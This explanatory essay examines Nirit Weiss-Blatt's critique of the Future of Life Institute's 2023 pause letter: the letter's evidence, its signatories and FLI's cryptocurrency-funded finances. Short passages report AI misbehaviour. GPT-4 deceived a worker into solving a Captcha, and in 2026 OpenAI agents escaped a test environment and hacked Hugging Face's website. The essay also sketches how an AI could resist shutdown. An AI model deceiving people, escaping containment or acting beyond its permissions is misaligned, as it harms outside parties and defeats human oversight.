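# Nirit Weiss-Blatt on the Future of Life Institute and the 2023 pause letter

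## What was the pause letter, and who is Nirit Weiss-Blatt?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. No laboratory stopped, but the letter made news around the world and drew much anger, including from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how journalists write about technology, attacked the letter within weeks and was still writing about FLI and its allies in 2026.

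### The Future of Life Institute

The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* page names five founders: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They launched the institute at MIT in May 2014. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, which Tallinn also co-founded, announced the launch in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The institute's stated mission was to support work for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future".

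An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic harm to humanity's future. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if civilisation could rebuild afterwards, because the harm would not be permanent. FLI has also campaigned on nuclear and autonomous weapons, but AI is its main concern.

Effective Altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, for instance with their money or careers. Malaria prevention is a typical cause. Some of the movement's main donors also fund work on AI risk, which is why EA comes up so often in disputes about FLI.

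According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, FLI began with conferences and research funding. It started a grant programme for AI safety in 2015, and in 2017 it brought researchers together for five days and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for the field. Its short film about autonomous weapons, *Slaughterbots*, came out the same year and has had over 100 million views by FLI's count. FLI also used open letters before 2023. Over 5,000 individuals and organisations have signed a 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, and a 2020 letter to the European Commission on AI regulation collected a little over 120 signatures. By headcount, FLI now does more advocacy than anything else, with 22 staff listed under policy in FLI's *Our people*, more than in all the other departments combined. All five founders still sit on the board.

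### What FLI asked for

FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several AI nonprofits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Elon Musk was one of them. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in the drafting (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

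The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and cites twelve books and papers in a footnote as support. The Asilomar Principles had called for planning and care in proportion to what advanced AI might do. FLI said the AI laboratories were doing neither, and were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control.

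FLI then asked four questions: whether people should let machines fill the channels of information with propaganda; whether they should automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones; whether they should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The first two concern harms that people could already picture in 2023, while the last two come from the literature on existential risk. FLI wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, but it did not argue for an answer to any of the questions. It also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. It then used OpenAI's own words against the company, replying "That point is now" to its statement that independent review before training,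 and a limit on the growth of computing power, might become important "at some point".

The letter called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that included every key actor. If the laboratories could not agree on one quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) left the threshold for the pause vague. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first morning of coverage that the letter did not define a model's "power" or include a method for checking that anyone had stopped. Two days later, FLI partly answered the first point. It wrote that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above a set amount, but it named no figure. It also stressed that the request was narrow, since only a handful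 of companies could train such models, products already on the market could stay there, and other AI research could continue.

The six months were meant for work. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a severe standard, and the footnote beneath it cites only a milder one, the OECD's principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Developers would meanwhile help policymakers to set up:

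- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real content from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

FLI conceded in its FAQs that all this would take longer than six months, but it hoped a pause would spur political action. On 12 April it followed the letter with a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. The letter ends with the hope of an "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have, and with the reminder that society has held back other technologies before. FLI's examples are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

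### Dates and signatures

FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, but it became public about a week later. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* puts publication on a Tuesday, which would be 28 March, while DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) puts it on Wednesday the 29th. A broken embargo probably explains the difference, since FLI says somebody shared the letter on social media before it was ready.

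The leak also let pranksters add fake signatures. Before the embargo lifted, the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates topped the list, so Altman seemed to be calling for a halt to his own company's work. Aguirre confirmed to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and said FLI had tightened its checks. Altman's name then came back, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared. Vice also found impostors signing as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI stopped displaying new names until its vetting could catch up.

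Besides Bengio, Russell and Musk, the genuine signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but Vice found nobody from OpenAI. Not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. Mostaque, for example, wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

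The number of signatures reported depends on the date. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. FLI's own counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026, which fits the "more than 30,000" that FLI had given since September 2023. The counter does not support the totals above 50,000 that have appeared in print.

### No laboratory paused

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "AI corporations have not paused" and, if anything, had sped up. No government imposed a moratorium either. Aguirre could point to an executive order from President Biden, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act, though the EU had begun drafting that law well before the letter.

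Opponents had said from the start that a pause would not work. Andrew Ng, another pioneer of deep learning, called it "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government involvement, which he thought would be even worse. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared many of FLI's fears, expected the research to continue in China. FLI answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described a collective action problem in which no company gains by stopping alone. FLI largely agreed, believing that the laboratories would like a pause but feared their competitors, so it wanted a joint public commitment.

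Pichai also guessed that the letter was really meant to start a conversation, and later remarks by Musk and Tegmark largely support this. Musk said in June 2023 that he had never thought anyone would accept the pause and had wanted to put his view on record. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had not expected an immediate pause either. His main aim was to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because worried people kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He thought the letter had been an overwhelming success at this. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had lost the fight for a moratorium but had helped to make deep fears about AI normal in public. FLI has since raised its demands. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with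 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

If the letter was meant to change how people talk about AI, someone who studies media coverage has as much right to judge it as a computer scientist does.

### A scholar of technology coverage

Weiss-Blatt started in technology public relations in 2005, working for international companies and entrepreneurs, and then became a technology reporter and deputy editor covering Israeli start-ups and inventions. In an interview for Emerald Publishing's *Understanding the Techlash era*, she recalled looking for academic work on technology journalism after her master's degree and finding none. She spent five years on a doctorate about it, and one of her examiners wrote "who cares about tech news?" After that, she was a research fellow at the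 University of Southern California's Annenberg School for five years.

Her book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021), came out of that research. "Techlash" is short for the backlash against large technology companies. She used a media-monitoring tool to collect more than a quarter of a million articles, interviewed reporters and public relations executives, and analysed the companies' statements to the press. She found that coverage in a typical earlier year peaked around product launches and business news, while in 2017 it peaked around scandals. Her interviewees attributed the change to Donald Trump's election and social media's role in it, and she added data breaches, extremist content and harassment cases as causes. She describes this history as a pendulum, with a long utopian swing followed by a dystopian one.

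The book criticises the technology companies. Weiss-Blatt found that they responded to every crisis in the same way: they blamed bad actors, apologised in ways that reduced their own responsibility, and promised that they were already working on a fix. She also complained that technology reporters before 2017 were too soft. Her later work on AI should therefore not be read as the reflex of someone who had always defended the industry.

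In 2022 Weiss-Blatt predicted that journalists would look at every new technology through a "Techlash filter". ChatGPT was released that November. *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023), an article for the technology blog Techdirt, was already describing a "current panic" over AI that had not reached its peak by 1 March 2023, four weeks before the pause letter became public. In it she asked reporters to cut down on both positive and negative hype. Her view of the coverage therefore did not begin with FLI, which is a reason to treat it as a considered position, but it also means that she already had a way of interpreting the letter when it appeared.

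She developed that view in further Techdirt articles and in a newsletter called *AI Panic*, her term for public alarm about AI that she considers exaggerated and deliberately promoted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* presents her broader criticism that the press offers readers a choice between AI that saves everyone and AI that kills everyone, with little attention to the many outcomes in between. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* links her concerns to early research on British headlines, which swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

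Over time she focused more on the organisations and donors behind the warnings. In a two-part newsletter piece, "The AI Panic Campaign", she wrote that AI safety groups test their messages on the public to win severe legal restrictions, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*. In April 2026, she accused a new documentary of absorbing the panic when it should have investigated it (Weiss-Blatt, 2026, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*). A few months earlier, she had named two "effective altruism billionaires" who fund the field, Dustin Moskovitz and FLI's co-founder, Tallinn.

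### Her three charges

Weiss-Blatt first made her case against the pause letter in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, an article in Techdirt. She announced it on her blog on 14 April 2023, in an entry that now appears below *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023). "Doomer" is her pejorative for people who predict that AI will wipe out humanity. The article is a polemic built from quotations and mockery, with no evidence comparable to the quarter of a million articles behind her book. Only a few paragraphs are about FLI. They come after an attack on Altman for using fear as marketing, in the middle of a longer attack on people who, she says, make a living from fear.

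Her first objection was that FLI offered no clear argument, no weighing of costs against benefits, and no evidence that advanced language models pose "an unprecedented existential risk", only speculative assumptions and rhetorical questions. She quoted only one of the letter's four questions, the one about nonhuman minds, and did not mention those about propaganda and jobs.

Weiss-Blatt reminded readers that Musk had funded FLI's launch and was still its biggest donor by far, and she presented the institute's mission as a result of his fears about AI. Her later accounts of FLI's wealth centre on a much larger gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum.

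Her newsletter takes its name from her charge that the letter fed a panic. "Instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic", she wrote, and she blamed both the press and the people it quoted. Within days of FLI's letter, *TIME* had published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that a six-month pause fell far short and wanted governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Weiss-Blatt treated the letter and the article as steps in one escalation. She summarised the letter as "governments should force a 6-month pause", which omits the voluntary agreement that FLI had asked for first, although she quoted the sentence about a moratorium further down. By the end of the year, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she was arguing more broadly that x-risk, backed by EA money, had taken over the AI industry,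 the coverage of AI and AI regulation.

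## Did the letter give evidence for its demand?

Weiss-Blatt criticized FLI's reasoning in a single paragraph of her Techdirt article, "The AI Doomers' Playbook". She complained that FLI made no clear argument, did not weigh the downsides, and offered rhetorical questions but no evidence. She followed this with comments from two people in the technology business. She did not mention the twelve works in FLI's footnote or the FAQs that FLI had published two weeks earlier.

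### The argument and its weak point

The letter does contain an argument, though readers have to put it together themselves. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) warned about risk and control, and added that the newest systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It then relied on its rule that developers must first be confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. FLI thought nobody had good reason to be that confident, so training should stop.

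The argument depends mostly on the rule, which FLI did not defend. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as drug regulation does. Someone who thinks developers may go ahead until a critic demonstrates harm can accept every factual claim in the letter and still reject the pause. The argument also doesn't justify drawing the line at GPT-4 or making the pause at least six months long.

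Weiss-Blatt's complaint about rhetorical questions is fair but limited. Hardly anyone would say yes when asked whether to risk losing control of civilisation, so the question doesn't help a reader decide whether training the next model carries that risk. But in December 2023 she went further, writing in Techdirt that FLI's reasoning took the form of "a rhetorical question" and again quoting only the one about nonhuman minds. FLI makes its factual claims, with footnotes, before the questions.

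Her first commentator, Keith Teare, chief executive of SignalRank Corporation, accused FLI of paternalism. He thought its staff felt superior and wanted to stop AI because they believed it would influence less intelligent people, which he called "an elitist point of view". This describes the proposal poorly, because FLI wanted to restrict a few laboratories and leave existing chatbots available to everyone, and it objected to technology executives making such decisions alone. Teare's charge of elitism is stronger when applied to the signatories, since FLI advertised that they included more than 1,800 CEOs and 1,500 professors, and the letter has no plan for consulting the public.

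Spencer Ante of Meta Foresight, part of Facebook's parent company, replied that much of the work FLI wanted was already happening, citing risk-mitigation tools, best practices, monitoring for misuse and learning from human feedback. FLI was too categorical when it wrote that adequate planning "is not happening". But companies choose and supervise the measures Ante cited themselves, whereas FLI wanted outside experts to audit shared rules. Meta was also building large language models, an interest that Weiss-Blatt did not mention.

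### What the footnotes support

The twelve works are four books and eight papers, and one of the books is by FLI's president, Tegmark. Three of the papers, including an early estimate of language models' effect on jobs, concern harms that the models were already causing or might soon cause. Another, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, considers how current and near-term AI could make other existential threats worse. The remaining eight works, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, are mostly about how hard it would be to control much more capable systems.

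This is decent support for the claim that AI "can pose profound risks", but it isn't evidence that the next language model would be dangerous. Much of the literature on control consists of reasoning about how a capable system with the wrong goals would behave, because nobody had such a system to observe. FLI did cite two papers on GPT-4, but as evidence of its abilities. To show that the laboratories acknowledged the risks, FLI cited an ABC News interview in which Altman said he was a little bit scared. Weiss-Blatt quoted the same interview as an example of fear used for marketing. Altman's statement is weak evidence of danger, whatever his motive was.

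She did, however, hold FLI to a stronger claim than it had made. "Unprecedented existential risk" is her wording, and the letter does not use "existential" or "extinction" outside the footnotes and the signatories' affiliations.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) give more specific cases. In 2022 researchers showed that a model meant for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a freelance worker into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. FLI also cited a news report of a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot. These are reasons for concern about AI in general, but the first did not involve a chatbot, and none required a model more powerful than GPT-4. On human-level AI, FLI argued that no natural law prevents it and that the consequences would be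 profound, but conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

The Future of Life Institute came closest to giving evidence about extinction in a footnote to *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper it published two days before Weiss-Blatt's article. The footnote cites a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", on the level of human extinction. The survey shows that the fear was not confined to a fringe, but it can't show that the fear is correct, since the respondents had no past cases from which to work out a probability.

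Weiss-Blatt was largely right about the letter's evidence. Whether the demand was still justified depends on who bears the burden of proof, which more citations would not have settled. FLI thought that ignorance about a powerful system was itself a reason to wait, while Weiss-Blatt thought that those who want to stop a technology must first show that it is dangerous.

### Detailed proposals, uncounted costs

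Weiss-Blatt also repeated a criticism of doomers in general from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wrote that they rarely discuss how their schemes would work and almost never discuss the downsides for society.

FLI's policy paper made specific proposals, so the charge of vagueness does not fit it. FLI wanted governments to require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of computing power, and to regulate AI chips so that their built-in software could alert officials to unauthorised training runs. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. If governments built national AI laboratories, at least 25% of the resources should go to technical safety projects. To support its claim that safety was neglected, FLI compared the nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with the about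 100 people it said were working full-time on making AI safe. It admitted in a footnote that its count of people was probably too low.

In the FAQs, FLI dismissed one drawback of a pause, the danger that other countries would catch up, in a few sentences. It answered the worry about lost progress by pointing out that biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and then made huge progress. We can't tell from one success what would be lost by pausing AI. The letter, the FAQs and the policy paper contain no estimate of what patients, businesses or scientists would lose if better models came later, or of what enforcing the ban would take.

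A six-month delay for a handful of companies might well do little harm. But FLI asked for "at least" six months, and its policy paper described a pause that would last until laboratories had protocols to make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That could take years, and nobody knows whether it is possible. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that there is a considerable chance a pause would become an indefinite ban in practice, and that the merits of a long moratorium need separate analysis. FLI should have done some of that analysis before asking governments to step in. Weiss-Blatt's objection about trade-offs is her strongest, although she did not try to estimate what a pause might prevent.

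### What early signatories believed

The signatures gave the letter much of its authority, so it matters what the signatories thought they were supporting. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of them for their views in *Why They're Worried*, a study written for a course there. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, some through questionnaires, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

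Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think it was the right step. They signed to make regulators and the public pay attention, or to give companies an excuse for caution. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Struckman and Kupiec also report that a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Their respondents talked more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, and power concentrated in a few companies. A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

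Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their study has serious limits. It was not peer reviewed, the sample is tiny, and MIT is overrepresented. FLI had approached the earliest signatories personally, so their views may differ from those of the thousands who signed later. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count of those who feared extinction. Neither questionnaire had a question about it, and "a large majority" is their summary of interviews and open answers.

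Still, it fits what Weiss-Blatt wrote in December 2023, that many signatories did not believe AI poses an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. She meant this as a point against the letter, and in one respect it is, because the more than 30,000 signatures don't show that as many people believed AI may wipe out humanity, or even that as many wanted a pause.

But the same fact also counts against her description of the letter. In that article she classed it as one of two open letters on existential risk, and treated it as part of an "extreme ideology" of human extinction. If experts could read the letter, reject the extinction scenario and sign anyway, it must have contained other reasons that they found good enough. Koppel thought FLI wanted as many people as possible to agree on some common ground. A letter written for that purpose will be vague about which danger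 justifies the demand. Weiss-Blatt noticed the vagueness, but wrote as though extinction were the only danger the letter raised.

Her claims about FLI's own priorities were better supported. FLI wrote openly about existential risk in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (May 2023).

### The researchers who objected to FLI's citation

Some of the angriest criticism came from people whose work FLI had cited in a footnote. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about ever larger language models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement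 from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, says that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Tegmark told Reuters that when FLI cites researchers, it claims only that they endorse the sentence containing the citation. This citation fails even by that standard, because the sentence is about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase the four authors rejected as hype. Dori-Hacohen objected too, because she and Bucknall argue in their paper that AI can worsen threats such as nuclear war without coming near human intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another of the cited researchers, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events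 with devastating consequences.

FLI replied in its FAQs that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, and that people can work on present and future risks together. The letter itself raises questions about propaganda and jobs but does not mention discrimination or bias.

Weiss-Blatt agrees with Bender and her colleagues, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", that FLI took speculative ideas for granted. She has also used their argument about distraction. Five days before the Playbook, Weiss-Blatt (2023) listed on her blog a podcast appearance titled "AI doomers are distracting us from the real problems". But Bender and her colleagues wanted to regulate AI companies at once for what they were already doing, while Weiss-Blatt, in the Playbook, let a Meta employee vouch for the companies' sense of responsibility. Lennard (2026) has since applied the argument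 about present harms to data centres and military AI, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

### After GPT-4

Companies have since released models far more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. By July 2026 the US government was treating some new models as a security problem, though a much less serious one than the end of civilisation. It had asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their skill at cyberattacks. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, it later asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first so that officials could assess the model's abilities, and OpenAI launched the model to the public that July.

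Opponents of limits on computing power can use this record. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 reproduced coverage of a report recommending that Congress outlaw training above a certain amount of computation, for example just above the level of GPT-4. A ban at that level would have blocked models that people now use every day. FLI's choice of computation as a proxy for power also looks worse now. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more computation in the main phase of training. GPT-5 did not, yet its capability was still somewhat above the trend.

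The absence of a disaster since the letter is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Someone who in March 2023 put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, spread evenly over the decade, would still have given humanity about a 96% chance of reaching December 2026. A sceptic would have said nearly 100%, so humanity's survival hardly favours either view. It does count against anyone who expected disaster from the first model after GPT-4, but FLI wrote only of minds that might "eventually" replace people.

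Weiss-Blatt has strengthened her claim since 2023, when she wrote that FLI had no evidence. In an April 2026 article on *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, she accused a documentary of false balance, which she defined as treating two views as equal when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. The absence of a catastrophe so far is not enough to support this stronger claim.

FLI's worry that nobody could reliably control these AI systems, however, now has better support than it had in the 2023 letter. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called the incident a tangible example of AI going rogue. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cited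 that year's reports of AI's destructive power as grounds for fear and aggressive regulation.

Breaking into a website shows some of the skill an AI system would need to cause human extinction. But the system would also have to pursue a harmful goal over a long period, gain enough power to threaten everyone, and keep people from shutting it down, and the break-in is little evidence that it would do these things. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI follow human intentions, still put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% that September. His estimate was prompted by a former researcher's viral post. Forlini took such warnings seriously, but she complained that the former researcher offered no proof or specific examples.

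## Who paid for the Future of Life Institute, and what does the money show?

Weiss-Blatt's second charge, about money, changed more than any other part of her case. She published three accounts of FLI's funding between April 2023 and December 2024. The main gift in the last account was more than sixty times as large as the main gift in the first, and came from a different donor.

### From Musk to Shiba Inu

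In the Playbook, published in Techdirt, she wrote that a $10 million donation from Musk had launched FLI in 2015, and that the Musk Foundation had supplied €3.5 million of a €4 million budget for 2021. That December, again in Techdirt, she wrote that Musk provided "nearly 90%" of FLI's funds. A year later, she replaced these figures in an endnote to *2024*, her Techdirt review of that year's AI panic, writing that FLI was "no longer a $2.4-million organization but a $674-million organization". She wrote that it had converted a donation of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke-themed cryptocurrency, into $665 million "using FTX/Alameda Research". FTX was Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and Alameda was his trading firm.

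Vitalik Buterin gave FLI the tokens in 2021, nearly two years before Weiss-Blatt called Musk the biggest donor by far. Her omission is partly excusable because the size of the gift became widely known only in 2024, when Politico reported it. Her first figures were in euros, so they probably came from FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations declare their funding. If so, the tokens were already missing from FLI's own declaration.

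FLI's American tax return for 2021, which Intellispect reproduces line by line, shows the mistake. FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions, of which $665.9 million was not cash. The remaining $4.6 million or so was roughly €4 million at that year's exchange rate, so her "total budget" was almost certainly FLI's income without the cryptocurrency. Musk's €3.5 million, about $4.1 million, was 88% of the €4 million budget she cited, but 0.6% of everything FLI received that year.

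Musk's money mattered more in FLI's early years. ProPublica, which collects nonprofits' tax filings, lists a little over $10 million in contributions to FLI for 2015 to 2018 combined, so his launch gift presumably arrived in instalments and made up most of FLI's income. But by the time of the pause letter, he was no longer a significant funder. FLI received $21,898 in donations in all of 2022 and relied on Buterin's gift.

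### Why $665 million became about $500 million

Buterin gave another large batch of SHIB to an Indian Covid relief fund. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told Fortune (2021) that the fund would probably get much less than the quoted price for its tokens. Few people were trading SHIB, so selling a large gift of it would push the price down.

In March 2026, Buterin gave his version of events on X. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, reported that he had expected FLI to cash out between $10 million and $25 million. FLI sold the shiba inu tokens for roughly $500 million.

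The difference between Buterin's $500 million and Weiss-Blatt's $665 million comes mostly from how FLI accounts for gifts. FLI records them at their fair value on arrival, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025. If it later sells them for less, it reports a loss. According to ProPublica, FLI lost $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021 and another $90.0 million in 2022. If the 2021 loss came entirely from the tokens, they brought FLI about $542 million. If both losses did, they brought in about $452 million. Buterin's figure is between these two estimates. Weiss-Blatt's is the value of the tokens when FLI received them, which is more than FLI ever had to spend.

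An item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*, disputes that FLI raised $500 million and attributes a sale of $463.9 million to the Indian fund. But both recipients could have raised large sums, and FLI's net assets grew from $2.4 million to $537.1 million during 2021. The item also cites a DL News report that the Indian donation went through Alameda. Weiss-Blatt cites no source in her endnote for her claim that FLI's tokens also went through Alameda. Even if they did, Alameda would have been providing a service by selling them for FLI, which would not make Bankman-Fried an FLI donor.

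Her $674 million is close to FLI's total receipts for 2021 before those losses, while her $2.4 million matches what FLI owned at the end of 2020. The proper comparison for the $2.4 million is the $537.1 million FLI owned at the end of 2021.

### Where the money went

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from FLI's tax filings and financial statements, including its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024.

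| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Grants within spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 4.3 |

Much of the money FLI gave away in 2022 went to organisations that its own founders run, so the last column alone makes FLI look nearly broke within two years of becoming rich. FLI gave $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation, which aims to help start three to five new organisations a year. The recipients reported exactly these sums in their 2022 filings, as Siviq and Cause IQ show, so Kindora, a database for grant seekers, must be wrong to date both grants to 2025.

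Lightcone exists mainly to make grants in support of the Future of Life Foundation's mission. Its four directors in 2022 were Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, all founders of FLI. According to Siviq, its only grant that year was $10 million to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor recommends where to send it. Lightcone still had $147.7 million at the end of December.

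These two founding grants make up about half of what FLI gave away in 2022. Kindora's list does not identify the recipients of most of the other $185 million, so any account of what Buterin's gift paid for has a large gap.

Some of the money has since come back to FLI. In 2025 Lightcone gave it $45.2 million, more than 99% of FLI's revenue that year, according to FLI's audited accounts. FLI described this as an unrestricted donation in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026)). In 2024, individual and new donors gave only $85,000, and FLI covered the rest of its costs from what it calls its endowment, according to its *Finances* page for that year.

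When Weiss-Blatt called FLI a $674 million organisation in December 2024, her figure was far too high for FLI itself, which ended that month with $5.1 million. But she was right that Buterin's gift had changed what sort of organisation it was, because its founders could draw on a large reserve held by a related entity and hardly needed to ask anyone else for money.

### How one gift swelled the total for the whole field

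FLI's tokens also raised Weiss-Blatt's estimate of how much money has funded warnings about x-risk. In December 2023 she put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. She later raised it to $883 million. In a post on X she pointed out that the totals "did not include FLI's $665 Million". By December 2024 her figure in Techdirt was $1.6 billion. Adding FLI's $665 million to the $883 million gives about $1.55 billion. She had also raised her count for Open Philanthropy from $735 million to about $780 million, which brings the sum to about $1.59 billion.

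Her sum is correct, but it combines different kinds of figures. Her earlier totals were mostly grants, whereas the $665 million is the paper value of a donation on the day FLI received it. FLI lost $123.6 million of that value on sales in 2021. In 2022 its investments, some of them presumably bought with the proceeds, lost another $150.8 million. The two losses equal about 41% of the donation's original value, and none of that money funded research, lobbying or advertising.

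The rest of the money did not all go to AI risk either. Excluding its 2022 grants, FLI spent about $102 million from 2021 to 2025, some of it on nuclear war research and biodiversity conservation. FLI also gave $8.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "truth-finding tools" and a better "informational ecosystem". In 2023 Weiss-Blatt deliberately left disinformation work out of her half-billion-dollar total because she wanted to count only money for x-risk. She should have applied the same rule to FLI. The correct amount to add is well below $665 million, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what happened to the 2022 grants.

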